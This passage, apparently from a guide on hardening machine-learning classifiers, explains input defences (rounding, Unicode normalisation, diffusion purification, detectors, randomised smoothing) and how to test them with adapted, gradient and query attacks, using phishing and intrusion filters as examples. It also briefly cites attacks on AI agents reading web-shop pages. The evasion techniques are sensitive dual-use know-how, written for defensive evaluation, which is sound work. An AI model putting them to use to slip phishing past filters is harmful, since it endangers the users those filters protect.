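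Worst-case splitting and bounded training require research code. Chen and colleagues published theirs as a small change to how XGBoost scores splits, which keeps the library's other features, and Andriushchenko and Hein released a separate program. Both date from 2019, so running them with current software will probably take some work. The trained model is still an ordinary set of thresholds and leaf values, so it predicts as fast as an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

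For a model already in service, a sensible order is to measure its robustness with a tree-specific attack, then try augmentation with realistic costs, and move to bounded training only if the gain is too small or the team needs a guarantee. Bounded training suits small and medium-sized tables best because of its training time.

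## Adding defences at the input

Input defences usually need only a model's predictions, so a team can add them to a TFLite file, a tree ensemble or a remote service without retraining. But most do far worse against attackers who know about them than in their designers' tests. The main exceptions are text normalisation, which reliably reverses a limited set of edits, and randomised smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness.

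### Reducing precision

*Feature squeezing* removes detail from an input before the model processes it, for example by storing colours with fewer bits or by blurring. JPEG compression similarly discards fine patterns that people barely notice. Both methods rely on adversarial changes being small and finely tuned, so that coarsening the input removes them but keeps the features that identify the class. They take almost no time, but coarser settings also remove useful detail and lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

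Rounding removes a change only if the value stays on the same side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the toy phishing filter from the background section rounds both features to the nearest tenth. For the page at (0.60, 0.30), any change smaller than 0.05 to either feature disappears. But a change of 0.051 to each feature gives (0.549, 0.351), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4). The sum x falls to −0.2 and the page gets through. Rounding therefore makes this page easier to disguise, because without it x would still be 0.14 and the attacker would have to change each feature by more than 0.071.

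The same thing happens in images. Reducing 256 colour levels to 8 leaves the remaining levels about 36 steps apart. If the original values are evenly spread and an attacker raises each by 8 steps, about 22% of them cross a boundary and jump by 36 steps, so the average change is still 8 steps.

Rounding works much better when ordinary values lie far from the boundaries. In the handwritten digits described earlier, most pixels are fully black or fully white, so rounding to 0 or 1 undoes any change of less than 0.5 to those pixels.

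### Normalising text

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters that look alike. A phisher can replace the Latin "a" in "account" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or insert a zero-width space inside the word. Readers see no difference, but the filter may no longer recognise the word. The effect resembles replacing words with an unknown token, which cut the accuracy of one of Hotoğlu and colleagues' spam filters to 55%.

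*Unicode normalisation* converts different forms of the same character to a single form. A text filter usually needs three steps:

1. Apply the standard form known as NFKC, which turns variants such as full-width letters and ligatures into ordinary letters. It doesn't change Cyrillic letters, because they belong to a different alphabet.
2. Use a table of lookalike characters, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes, to map the remaining lookalikes to a common form.
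3. Delete invisible characters.

These steps take very little time, but they can damage legitimate text. Persian, several Indian scripts and many emoji need some of the invisible characters. Applying the lookalike table to a Russian message would leave it in a mix of alphabets, so it is safer to apply the table only to words that already mix them. Cyrillic letters inside English words are also suspicious, and normalisation removes that evidence. The team can keep it by counting the replacements and flagging messages with many of them.

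Normalisation completely protects a deterministic filter against the edits it reverses, however much the attacker knows, because the original and edited messages become the same text before the filter classifies them. It does not protect against synonyms, deleted words or harmless padding, so an attacker can switch to those.

### Gradient masking and the 2018 re-evaluation

Rounding the input makes a model's gradient zero or undefined, and random changes to the input make the gradient noisy. Both cause *gradient masking*, in which gradient-based attacks fail and the model seems robust, although altered inputs that fool it still exist.

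Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks adapted to those seven defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits set by the original papers. The table shows four of the seven.

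| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, designers' tests | Accuracy under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each colour value as a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Transformations such as JPEG compression and rebuilding images from clean patches | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

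The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Adapted attacks work because a preprocessing step must leave ordinary inputs almost unchanged, or the model would stop recognising them. When a step's output stays close to its input, its overall slope is about 1, even if the exact slope at a given point is zero or undefined. An attacker can therefore estimate the gradient as if the step were absent. The straight-through estimator for quantised networks uses the same approximation.

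Randomness has a similar weakness. The model must classify most random versions of an ordinary input correctly, so those versions have a lot in common. An attacker can average over many of them to find changes that fool the model on most versions. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted it as successful on an image only if the model misclassified that image ten times out of ten.

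Gradient masking can also undermine adversarial training, because the training attack relies on the same gradients. Adversarial training with the colour-encoding defence seemed to raise robust accuracy to 80%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports the same weakness in tests of AI agents reading web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, but both drops are well outside the margin of error.

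### Purifying inputs with a generative model

*Purification* uses a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data, to rebuild each input before classification. It assumes that the rebuilt version will resemble ordinary data and so won't contain the attacker's changes. Recent purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The purifier first mixes the input x with random noise:

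noisy input = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise

The defence then removes the noise, usually in many small steps. With α = 0.9 and colour values between −1 and 1, the noise is about five times as large as an adversarial change of 8/255, which equals 0.063 on this scale. The noise hides the change to any single value but not the overall pattern. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.063, each in the most damaging direction, the changes add up to about 193, while the noise mostly cancels out and adds up to only about 18. The protection therefore depends on the denoiser replacing the attacker's pattern with natural detail.

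Purifiers don't reliably remove an attacker's changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that they usually weaken the changes by smoothing them and rarely restore the original input. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes much of the protection to randomness, because purifiers could not remove the changes when the attacker knew the random numbers in advance. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test under similar conditions in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8%.

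DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, has a published robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still uses that figure as a baseline. But *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identifies two problems with earlier tests of purifiers. The software often computed gradients through the purifier incorrectly, which weakened the attacks. Most tests also purified each adversarial example only once, although the result depends on random noise.

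Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that testing each input with a single purification understates the risk from attackers who resubmit the same input. Suppose an altered page gets past the filter on 10% of random draws. The filter would usually block the page in a single test, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Kassis and colleagues point out that spammers and phishers can often retry as many times as they like.

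A *majority vote* over several purified copies guards against such lucky draws. With eleven copies and the same 10% failure rate, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. To beat the vote, the attacker needs a change that works on more than half of the draws.

With correct gradients and ten purified copies of each image, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% by majority vote and 17.19% if one wrong copy counted as a successful attack. The tests used 256 images, so the first figure could be off by about 6 points either way. Even the top of that range is below the 50% that PGD training with averaged weights reached in Pan's tests at the same budget.

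How the attacker calculated the gradient made a large difference. When the attack treated the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, the shortcut that defeated simpler defences, accuracy by majority vote was still 72.27%. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this shortcut suits blurring and JPEG compression but not diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially. Exact gradients work better because the denoiser is a neural network, and an attacker can make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

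Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes over wide areas of an image and limits them by visual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 3.13%. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers fall to 0.0% accuracy under this attack and reports much better results for its own purifier.

An independent test could still lower TARO's results, as happened with another purifier, MimicDiffusion. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 92.26%, but their software ignored part of the purifier when computing the gradient. With that fixed, accuracy fell to 27.73% by majority vote over 128 copies, and to 4.30% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.

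Purification lowers clean accuracy moderately. DiffPure's was 89.06% with one copy and 91.02% with a vote, compared with about 95% for an undefended network. *Keep It Real* (2025) identifies heavy computation as a major drawback, since denoising step by step can take hundreds of passes through a large network, and a vote multiplies that number. A phishing filter would also need a generative model of web pages or messages, and Talluri lists text purification among the areas researchers have yet to evaluate.

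### Detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs

A detector flags altered inputs instead of repairing them. This works only if adversarial changes leave a recognisable trace. One type compares the model's outputs before and after squeezing the input, and flags the input if they differ greatly. Others measure how far an input lies from similar examples, or how badly a generative model reconstructs it.

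A detector's false alarms reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on how the system handles flagged inputs. Blocking every flagged page would annoy users. In a two-stage filter like Chrome's, the detector could instead send flagged pages to the server-side check, even when the local model gives them a low score. A false alarm would then cause a server request rather than a wrong warning.

Attackers can also exploit a detector's mistakes by looking for inputs that fool both the detector and the classifier. Athalye and colleagues examined seven masking-based methods, one of which was a measure for detecting adversarial examples by their distance from neighbouring data points. It failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it, provided the examples fooled the classifier with high confidence. Accuracy with this detector in place was 5%.

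In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) try to give detection a mathematical basis. Their detector expresses each pixel value in hundredths and rounds it up or down to the next prime number, according to a secret pattern, so 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. It then compares the images nearest to the input in this rounded form with those nearest to it in a neural network's internal representation. An attack tends to move an image much further in the internal representation than in the rounded form, and the detector flags the mismatch.

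Kaul and colleagues prove limits on the mismatch under stated assumptions and report consistently strong detection, including against adaptive attackers. These results come from the method's own designers, as did the early figures for purification. The method needs a network's internal representation, which many inference files and prediction services don't provide. It also relies on a secret, so it suits a server better than a filter like Chrome's, whose files anyone can inspect on their own machine.

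### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* also adds noise and takes a vote, but it gives a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks the team has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest form of the guarantee for Gaussian noise. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add separate Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every feature of each copy.
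2. Classify all the copies and choose the most common class.
3. From a fresh set of noisy copies, calculate p, a cautious lower bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that the model puts in that class.
4. If p is above one half, certify that no change with an L2 size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, about 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

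To see where the formula comes from, suppose the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a page as phishing. The copies form a cloud around the page, and if an attacker moves the page by a distance r, the whole cloud moves with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, the vote for phishing falls the most if the model's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, with 90% of the cloud on the phishing side at the start.

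Along the direction of the move, the cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The boundary is therefore σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre at first, and closer by r after the move. The share of the cloud still behind it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Phishing is guaranteed more than half of the vote if the size of the change, r, is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of size 0.2 leaves phishing with at least 68% of the vote, and it takes a change of at least 0.32 to bring that down to 50%.

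The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it also works for tree ensembles. In the two-tree filter from the previous section, the page counts as phishing when more than 55% of its links lead to other sites, and 60% of them do. With σ = 0.05, that is one standard deviation above the threshold, so 84% of the noisy copies count as phishing. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, which gives a radius of 0.05. This is also the smallest change that fools the filter. Smoothing measures this filter's robustness from its predictions alone, but doesn't make the filter any harder to fool.

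The team can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the class and another 100,000 to estimate its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying a larger radius takes a larger sample. At σ = 0.25 and the same confidence, if every copy is given the same class, 100 copies certify a radius of 0.375, 1,000 certify 0.62, and 100,000 certify 0.95.

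Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies of the photograph, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause abstentions on purpose, so a phishing filter should treat them as suspicious.

A higher σ allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a smoothed network had 67% clean accuracy and kept 49% under any change with an L2 size below 0.5. A version with more noise certified a radius of 3.0 for only 12% of images, and its clean accuracy was 44%.

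The guarantee covers only the stated norm and radius. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual L∞ budget, produces an L2 change of 1.74, more than five times the 0.32 in the example. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out such an attack, which people would barely notice. A certified answer can also be wrong, since the certificate shows only that the answer won't change within the radius.

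Gaussian noise doesn't suit features such as the presence of a security certificate, and a single σ makes little sense for features measured in different units. Other noise can give guarantees for other kinds of change, such as inserted or deleted words, but each type covers only the changes it was designed for.

Researchers are trying to reduce the computation required. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes the usual thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image as prohibitive, and argues that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses. Running time is probably the bigger problem for most filters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, but its method uses a linear approximation of the network, which normally requires gradients.

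Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a faster test that they calibrate on ordinary inputs. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 passes each, while the faster test certified 56% with 51. But its guarantee holds only on average. In this experiment, the guarantee was that at most 5% of future inputs would pass the test after an attacker had changed the model's answer. It also assumes that inputs resemble the calibration data before an attacker alters them. This is doubtful for phishing, because phishers design the original pages too.

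### Placing a denoiser in front of a fixed model

Smoothing gives useful guarantees only if the model usually classifies noisy inputs correctly. A model trained without such noise spreads its votes over many classes, so p is low and the program certifies little or nothing. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their networks on noisy images, but a fixed inference file or a remote service can't be retrained this way.

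Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead put a denoiser in front of the fixed model to clean each noisy copy before the model classifies it. The denoiser's task is easier than a purifier's because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, not unknown changes from an attacker. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single model, so the guarantee also covers attacks aimed at the denoiser.

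Salman and colleagues first trained denoisers to reproduce the clean image, then fine-tuned them to preserve the classifier's answer. The fine-tuning uses gradients through the classifier. When those gradients weren't available, they used other classifiers as stand-ins. On ImageNet, smoothing an ordinary network without a denoiser certified 4% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. A denoiser trained with stand-ins raised this to 31%, and one trained with the network's own gradients raised it to 33%. A network trained on noisy images reached 52%, so retraining is still better where possible.

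The method also worked on four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's. The researchers sent 100 noisy copies of each image, which was enough to certify small radii. A customer who pays per request would pay about 100 times as much per image.

Better denoisers have since improved the results. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a publicly available diffusion model and classifier without training either. They certified 71.1% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone. Removing the noise in a single step was faster than the usual gradual process and gave more accurate classifications. Even so, at their speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

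### Comparing the mechanisms

Unicode normalisation is worth adding to almost every text filter. Smoothing suits images and other numerical inputs when a small L2 guarantee is useful and the team can run many predictions per input. The evidence for the other mechanisms is too weak for a team to rely on them against attackers who know about them, though they may still stop attackers who don't.

| Mechanism | What it needs from the model | Evidence for it | Running cost per input |
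|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing precision | Predictions | Tests only; adapted attacks removed most or all of the protection | One prediction |
| Unicode normalisation | Predictions on text that the team can edit first | Certain for the edits it reverses, none for others | One prediction |
| Diffusion purification | Predictions, plus a generative model of the data | Tests only; adapted attacks removed much or nearly all of the protection | Up to hundreds of denoising passes, multiplied by the number of votes |
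| Detection | Predictions, and often internal values | Mostly tests; some proofs under assumptions | From one extra prediction to a search through stored examples, plus handling false alarms |
| Randomised smoothing | Predictions from a model that tolerates noise | Proof for one norm and radius, with a small chance of error | About 100 predictions for an answer, 1,000 to 100,000 for a certificate |
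| Smoothing with a denoiser | Predictions from any model, plus a denoiser | The same proof | The same number of predictions, each with a denoising pass |

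## Testing the hardened model in the form that ships

A hardened model can look more robust than it is because the test attack was too weak, or because the team tested the training checkpoint and then deployed a different file. This procedure guards against both:

1. Fix the budget, the attacker's access and the decision threshold before running any attack.
2. Run AutoAttack on each version of the model that supplies gradients.
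3. Run query attacks, which need only predictions, on every version.
4. Design an attack around the particular defence, and run that too.
5. Run all the resulting adversarial examples through the exported file, and count an input as lost if any of them fools it.

The threshold matters because a filter can seem more robust just by flagging more pages. The toy phishing filter scored its altered page just under 0.49, so a threshold of 0.45 would catch that page but also flag more legitimate ones. The team should choose the threshold on unaltered validation data, at a false-alarm rate that users can tolerate, and keep it for every test. With the threshold fixed, the most useful result for a phishing filter is the share of phishing pages it still catches.

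The test attacker should have everything a real attacker could get. If the model runs on users' machines, that means the whole model file. A model on a server needs both a black-box test and, as a worst case, a white-box test.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune it for each new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

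- Auto-PGD with the standard loss is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and then restarts from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss works in the same way but maximises a different quantity, explained below.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. At each step it treats the nearby boundary as flat and moves towards it.
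- Square Attack makes random changes and needs no gradients. It may query the model up to 5,000 times per input.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss solves a problem with very confident models. A network produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.87, so the standard loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by ten would not change any of the network's verdicts, but the probability would rise to about 0.999999998. The gradient would then be so small that the computer might round it to zero. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

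DLR loss = −(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

It equals −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(50 − 30) / (50 − 10) = −0.5 after it.

This formula needs at least three classes, and the version in AutoAttack, which targets one wrong class at a time, needs four. A phishing filter has only two, so the team has to change the set of attacks. A reasonable substitute is to run Auto-PGD on the difference between the two logits, which in the toy filter is the sum x, and to add Square Attack and the untargeted version of FAB.

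Croce and Hein's re-test (see the background section) included 49 models that give the same answer each time they see an input. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 8. The individual attacks sometimes failed badly. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the standard loss and 0.00% with the DLR loss. On another model, AutoAttack's four attacks left accuracy between 31.19% and 64.22% when run alone, but together they lowered it to 29.35% because they didn't all fool the same images.

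Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but a good result does not prove that a model is robust. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Attacks that only query the model

Three query attacks appear in most toolkits and get their information in different ways. *ZOO* (Chen, 2017) estimates the gradient from the model's scores by changing features slightly and measuring how the score changes.

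*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) attacks a model without estimating a gradient. It changes a random square patch of the image by about the full perturbation budget, keeps the change if the loss rises, and repeats with progressively smaller patches. In a table of features, where neighbouring columns have no special relation, this amounts to changing random groups of columns.

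Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, need only the verdict. *Back in Black* (2021) describes the steps:

1. Add random noise to the input until the verdict changes.
2. Search between the noisy input and the original for a point on the decision boundary.
3. Try small random moves around that point, and use the verdicts to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class.
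4. Move in that direction, then return to step 2.

The two-tree phishing filter's score is a step function, which affects these attacks differently. The filter flags the page at (0.60, 0.30), but the verdict changes once the share of outside links falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Small nudges don't change the score, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero. Square Attack, with a budget of 0.06, moves features up or down by that full amount. If it moves both features at random, two of the four combinations get past the filter, so four independent tries have a 94% chance of at least one success. HopSkipJump samples at the boundary, where even a tiny move can change the verdict, so it can detect that reducing the share of outside links helps evade the filter.

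ZOO is therefore a poor test of tree ensembles. Square Attack suits models that return scores, and HopSkipJump suits those that return only labels. If the team has access to the trees themselves, the tree-specific attacks described earlier are better than all three.

Quantised files cause a similar problem for ZOO, because an 8-bit output has only 256 possible scores and rounding usually hides the effect of a small change to the input.

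### Signs that the attack failed, not the model

Gradient masking makes a model look robust when the attack has failed to find its weaknesses. The table lists warning signs that take little extra work to check.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A query attack does more damage than a gradient attack | The gradient attack has more information, so it should do at least as well | A different loss, or gradients that skip the masking step |
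| Most entries of the input gradient are zero | The attack has no direction to follow | Dividing the logits by a constant, or the DLR loss |
| Examples made on another model work better than direct attacks | The model makes the mistakes, but the direct attack can't find them | Attacking a smooth copy of the model |
| FGSM does more damage than PGD | PGD takes more steps within the same budget | Larger steps, then the other checks |
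| Accuracy stays high at a very large budget | The attacker could turn the input into one from another class | Checking the attack code for errors |

Croce and Hein's results include a clear case of the first sign. One CIFAR-10 model had 32.34% accuracy under the best gradient attack but only 20.44% under Square Attack. FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images, so the attack had failed on every image. The four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.50%, compared with a published figure of 52.4%.

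Another of their models had a gradient of zero for almost every colour value. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the standard loss, but 41.16% with the DLR loss. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, also made ordinary PGD much more effective.

A team should also check that more steps no longer strengthen the attack. Rehman and Shafique (2026) did this in *AERIAL* for networks that identify imagined movements from brain signals. Accuracy under their PGD attack was 37.36% at 10, 20 and 50 steps. PGD also reduced accuracy at least as much as FGSM at every budget, so the attack was probably near its full strength. The unchanged accuracy alone would have shown little, because an attack that gets only zero gradients also gives the same result after any number of steps.

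Adversarially trained models need these checks too. Talluri cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of β, batch size and learning rate.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

AutoAttack has a variant for defences that add randomness. At each step, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients computed at the same point, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 predictions. The variant leaves out FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. In all nine tests of randomised defences, the variant found lower accuracy than the designers had published, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them.

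No fixed set of attacks can anticipate every defence, so the team should list each step between the raw input and the final verdict and design the attack to get past each one. Suppose a phishing filter normalises its text, runs a detector and gives up on pages that take too long to process. The adapted attack should use edits that normalisation doesn't reverse, look for pages that pass both the detector and the classifier, and include pages that are slow to process. An attack of this kind exposed MeanSparse, described earlier.

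### How many inputs to attack

Query attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on a few hundred inputs. The result then depends on which inputs they happened to pick. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n inputs is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 36% on 300 inputs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 300) = 0.054, or about 5 points either way. With 120 inputs the margin is almost 9 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 8,900 inputs.

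A team can measure the effect of hardening more precisely by attacking the same inputs before and after. Suppose that, out of 300 inputs, the hardened model resists the attack on 30 where the original failed but fails on 10 where the original resisted. The gain is 6.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With two separate samples of 300, the margin would be about 8 points, and the team couldn't distinguish the gain from chance.

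### A case where the choice of attack decided the result

Rajhans and Khawarev's study of phishing and network-intrusion classifiers shows most of these problems in realistic security data. The phishing dataset uses 48 features to describe 10,000 web addresses and pages. The main intrusion dataset, UNSW-NB15, has 82,332 records of network traffic. Rajhans and Khawarev scaled every feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation, and allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

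They summarised the results in a *robustness index*, which is the average accuracy under attack over all budgets from 0 to 0.3:

index = (1 / 0.3) × area under the curve of accuracy against budget

They estimated the area from ten evenly spaced budgets. For example, if accuracy falls steadily from 1.0 with no attack to 0.2 at a budget of 0.15, halfway through the range, and then stays there, the first half averages 0.6 and the second half 0.2, so the index is 0.4. The index includes accuracy with no attack and with very small budgets, so it can be much higher than accuracy at the full budget.

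| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 97.7% | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Intrusion | Random forest | 96.4% | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| Intrusion | XGBoost | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |

The XGBoost phishing detector seems almost immune under ZOO, and better than the random forest, but it is far worse under Square Attack. ZOO fails here, as it did on the two-tree filter, because a small nudge rarely moves a feature across one of XGBoost's thresholds, so the estimated slope is zero. ZOO was allowed more queries than Square Attack, 980 per page at each budget compared with 150. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 didn't change XGBoost's index on the phishing data.

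This gap is much too large to be sampling error. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison with five random seeds on each of four datasets, including two more sets of network traffic. The average gap between ZOO and Square Attack ranged from 0.534 to 0.575, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

HopSkipJump also gave a misleading result for the intrusion-detection random forest, leaving it with an index of 0.844, compared with 0.184 under Square Attack. HopSkipJump ran for only eight rounds with 20 samples each, and on 120 inputs instead of 300. A longer search might have done much better.

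### Why PGD looked weaker than FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarev also attacked a small neural network with gradients. On the phishing data, the network's index was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD, so the one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step one. This is one of the warning signs in the table, but here the step size caused it. By default, PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, while FGSM moved every feature by the whole budget, which went up to 0.30.

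A test of other step sizes on the intrusion data fits this explanation.

| Attack | Step size | Furthest the steps could move a feature | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | The whole budget | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.30, limited by the budget | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 0.30, limited by the budget | 0.674 |

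PGD did less damage than FGSM until its steps could cover the largest budget, and then it did more. The researchers instead attribute PGD's weaker results to the projection step, which clips changes that exceed a small budget. But clipping leaves a feature at the edge of the budget, where FGSM also puts it, so it can't explain why PGD was weaker.

They recommend a step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps, which makes the steps add up to exactly the budget. The earlier advice was that the steps should add up to more than the budget. Rehman and Shafique's 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, add up to five times the budget.

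### What retraining on Square Attack examples achieved

The researchers then hardened the tree ensembles by black-box augmentation. They ran Square Attack on training examples with the full budget of 0.3, added altered copies equal in number to a quarter of the training set, and retrained. The table gives the index under Square Attack.

| Data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
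| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| Intrusion | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost's index on phishing doubled, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The random forest for intrusion detection also improved, but it still had little protection against larger changes, which the index doesn't show. Its accuracy was 32% at a budget of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3.

The decline in the phishing random forest may be partly chance. The unhardened forest had an index of 0.793 in the main test and 0.769 in this one, so repeating the measurement changed the index by about half as much as retraining did. The researchers suggest that the training budget was too large for a model that was already fairly robust. They recommend choosing the budget by validation, which is good advice even if the decline was chance.

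The main weakness of this evidence is that Square Attack generated both the training examples and the main test examples. The large gains show that the models learned to resist Square Attack, but the results from other attacks are only weak evidence of broader robustness. On the intrusion data, the random forest's index under HopSkipJump did not change, while XGBoost's rose by 0.081, which is close to the margin of error for 120 inputs. A search of 150 queries is also short compared with AutoAttack's 5,000, so a longer search might lower all the figures.

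Many of the phishing features have only two or three valid values, but the attacks were not limited to those, so Square Attack could set a yes-or-no feature to something like 0.15. Some of XGBoost's weakness may therefore come from thresholds that lie very close to common values, as in the digit classifiers described earlier. A real page could not have the in-between values needed to cross those thresholds. A team could find out how much they matter by rerunning the attack with only valid values.

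### Testing the exported file

Exporting a model can change its answers even without quantisation, often because the new program prepares inputs differently. In *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati tested image classifiers in TFLite and PyTorch Mobile on an Android phone. Preprocessing started from colour values between 0 and 255 for the TensorFlow models and between 0 and 1 for the PyTorch models, and one model needed its colour channels in reverse order. The researchers saved the adversarial images as PNG files, which preserve every pixel value, whereas JPEG compression would have altered the attack.

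The team should therefore first compare the checkpoint and the exported file on clean inputs, as described earlier. It can then test the exported file in three ways:

- Replay the adversarial examples that succeeded against the checkpoint.
- Attack a version that supplies gradients and imitates the file closely, such as a simulation of the rounding with the straight-through estimator or a copy converted with a tool like REOM, and replay those examples.
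- Run Square Attack or HopSkipJump directly on the file.

Testing a quantised file with direct attacks alone can give badly misleading results. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) attacked three small image classifiers for microcontrollers, each in full precision and in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier. Before any attack, it was 88.3% in full precision and 87.5% in 8 bits.

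| Attack | Full-precision model | 8-bit model, examples from the full-precision model | 8-bit model, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (L∞) | 6.1% | 29.9% | 82.3% |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 39.6% | 87.5% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 9.8% | Not tested |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 78.4% | Not tested |

The 8-bit model seems hardly affected under direct attack, but adversarial examples made against the full-precision model fooled it far more often, which is a sign of gradient masking. Costa and Pinto estimated each version's gradients by slightly changing the inputs and found that 88% were zero in the 8-bit model, compared with 70% in the full-precision model.

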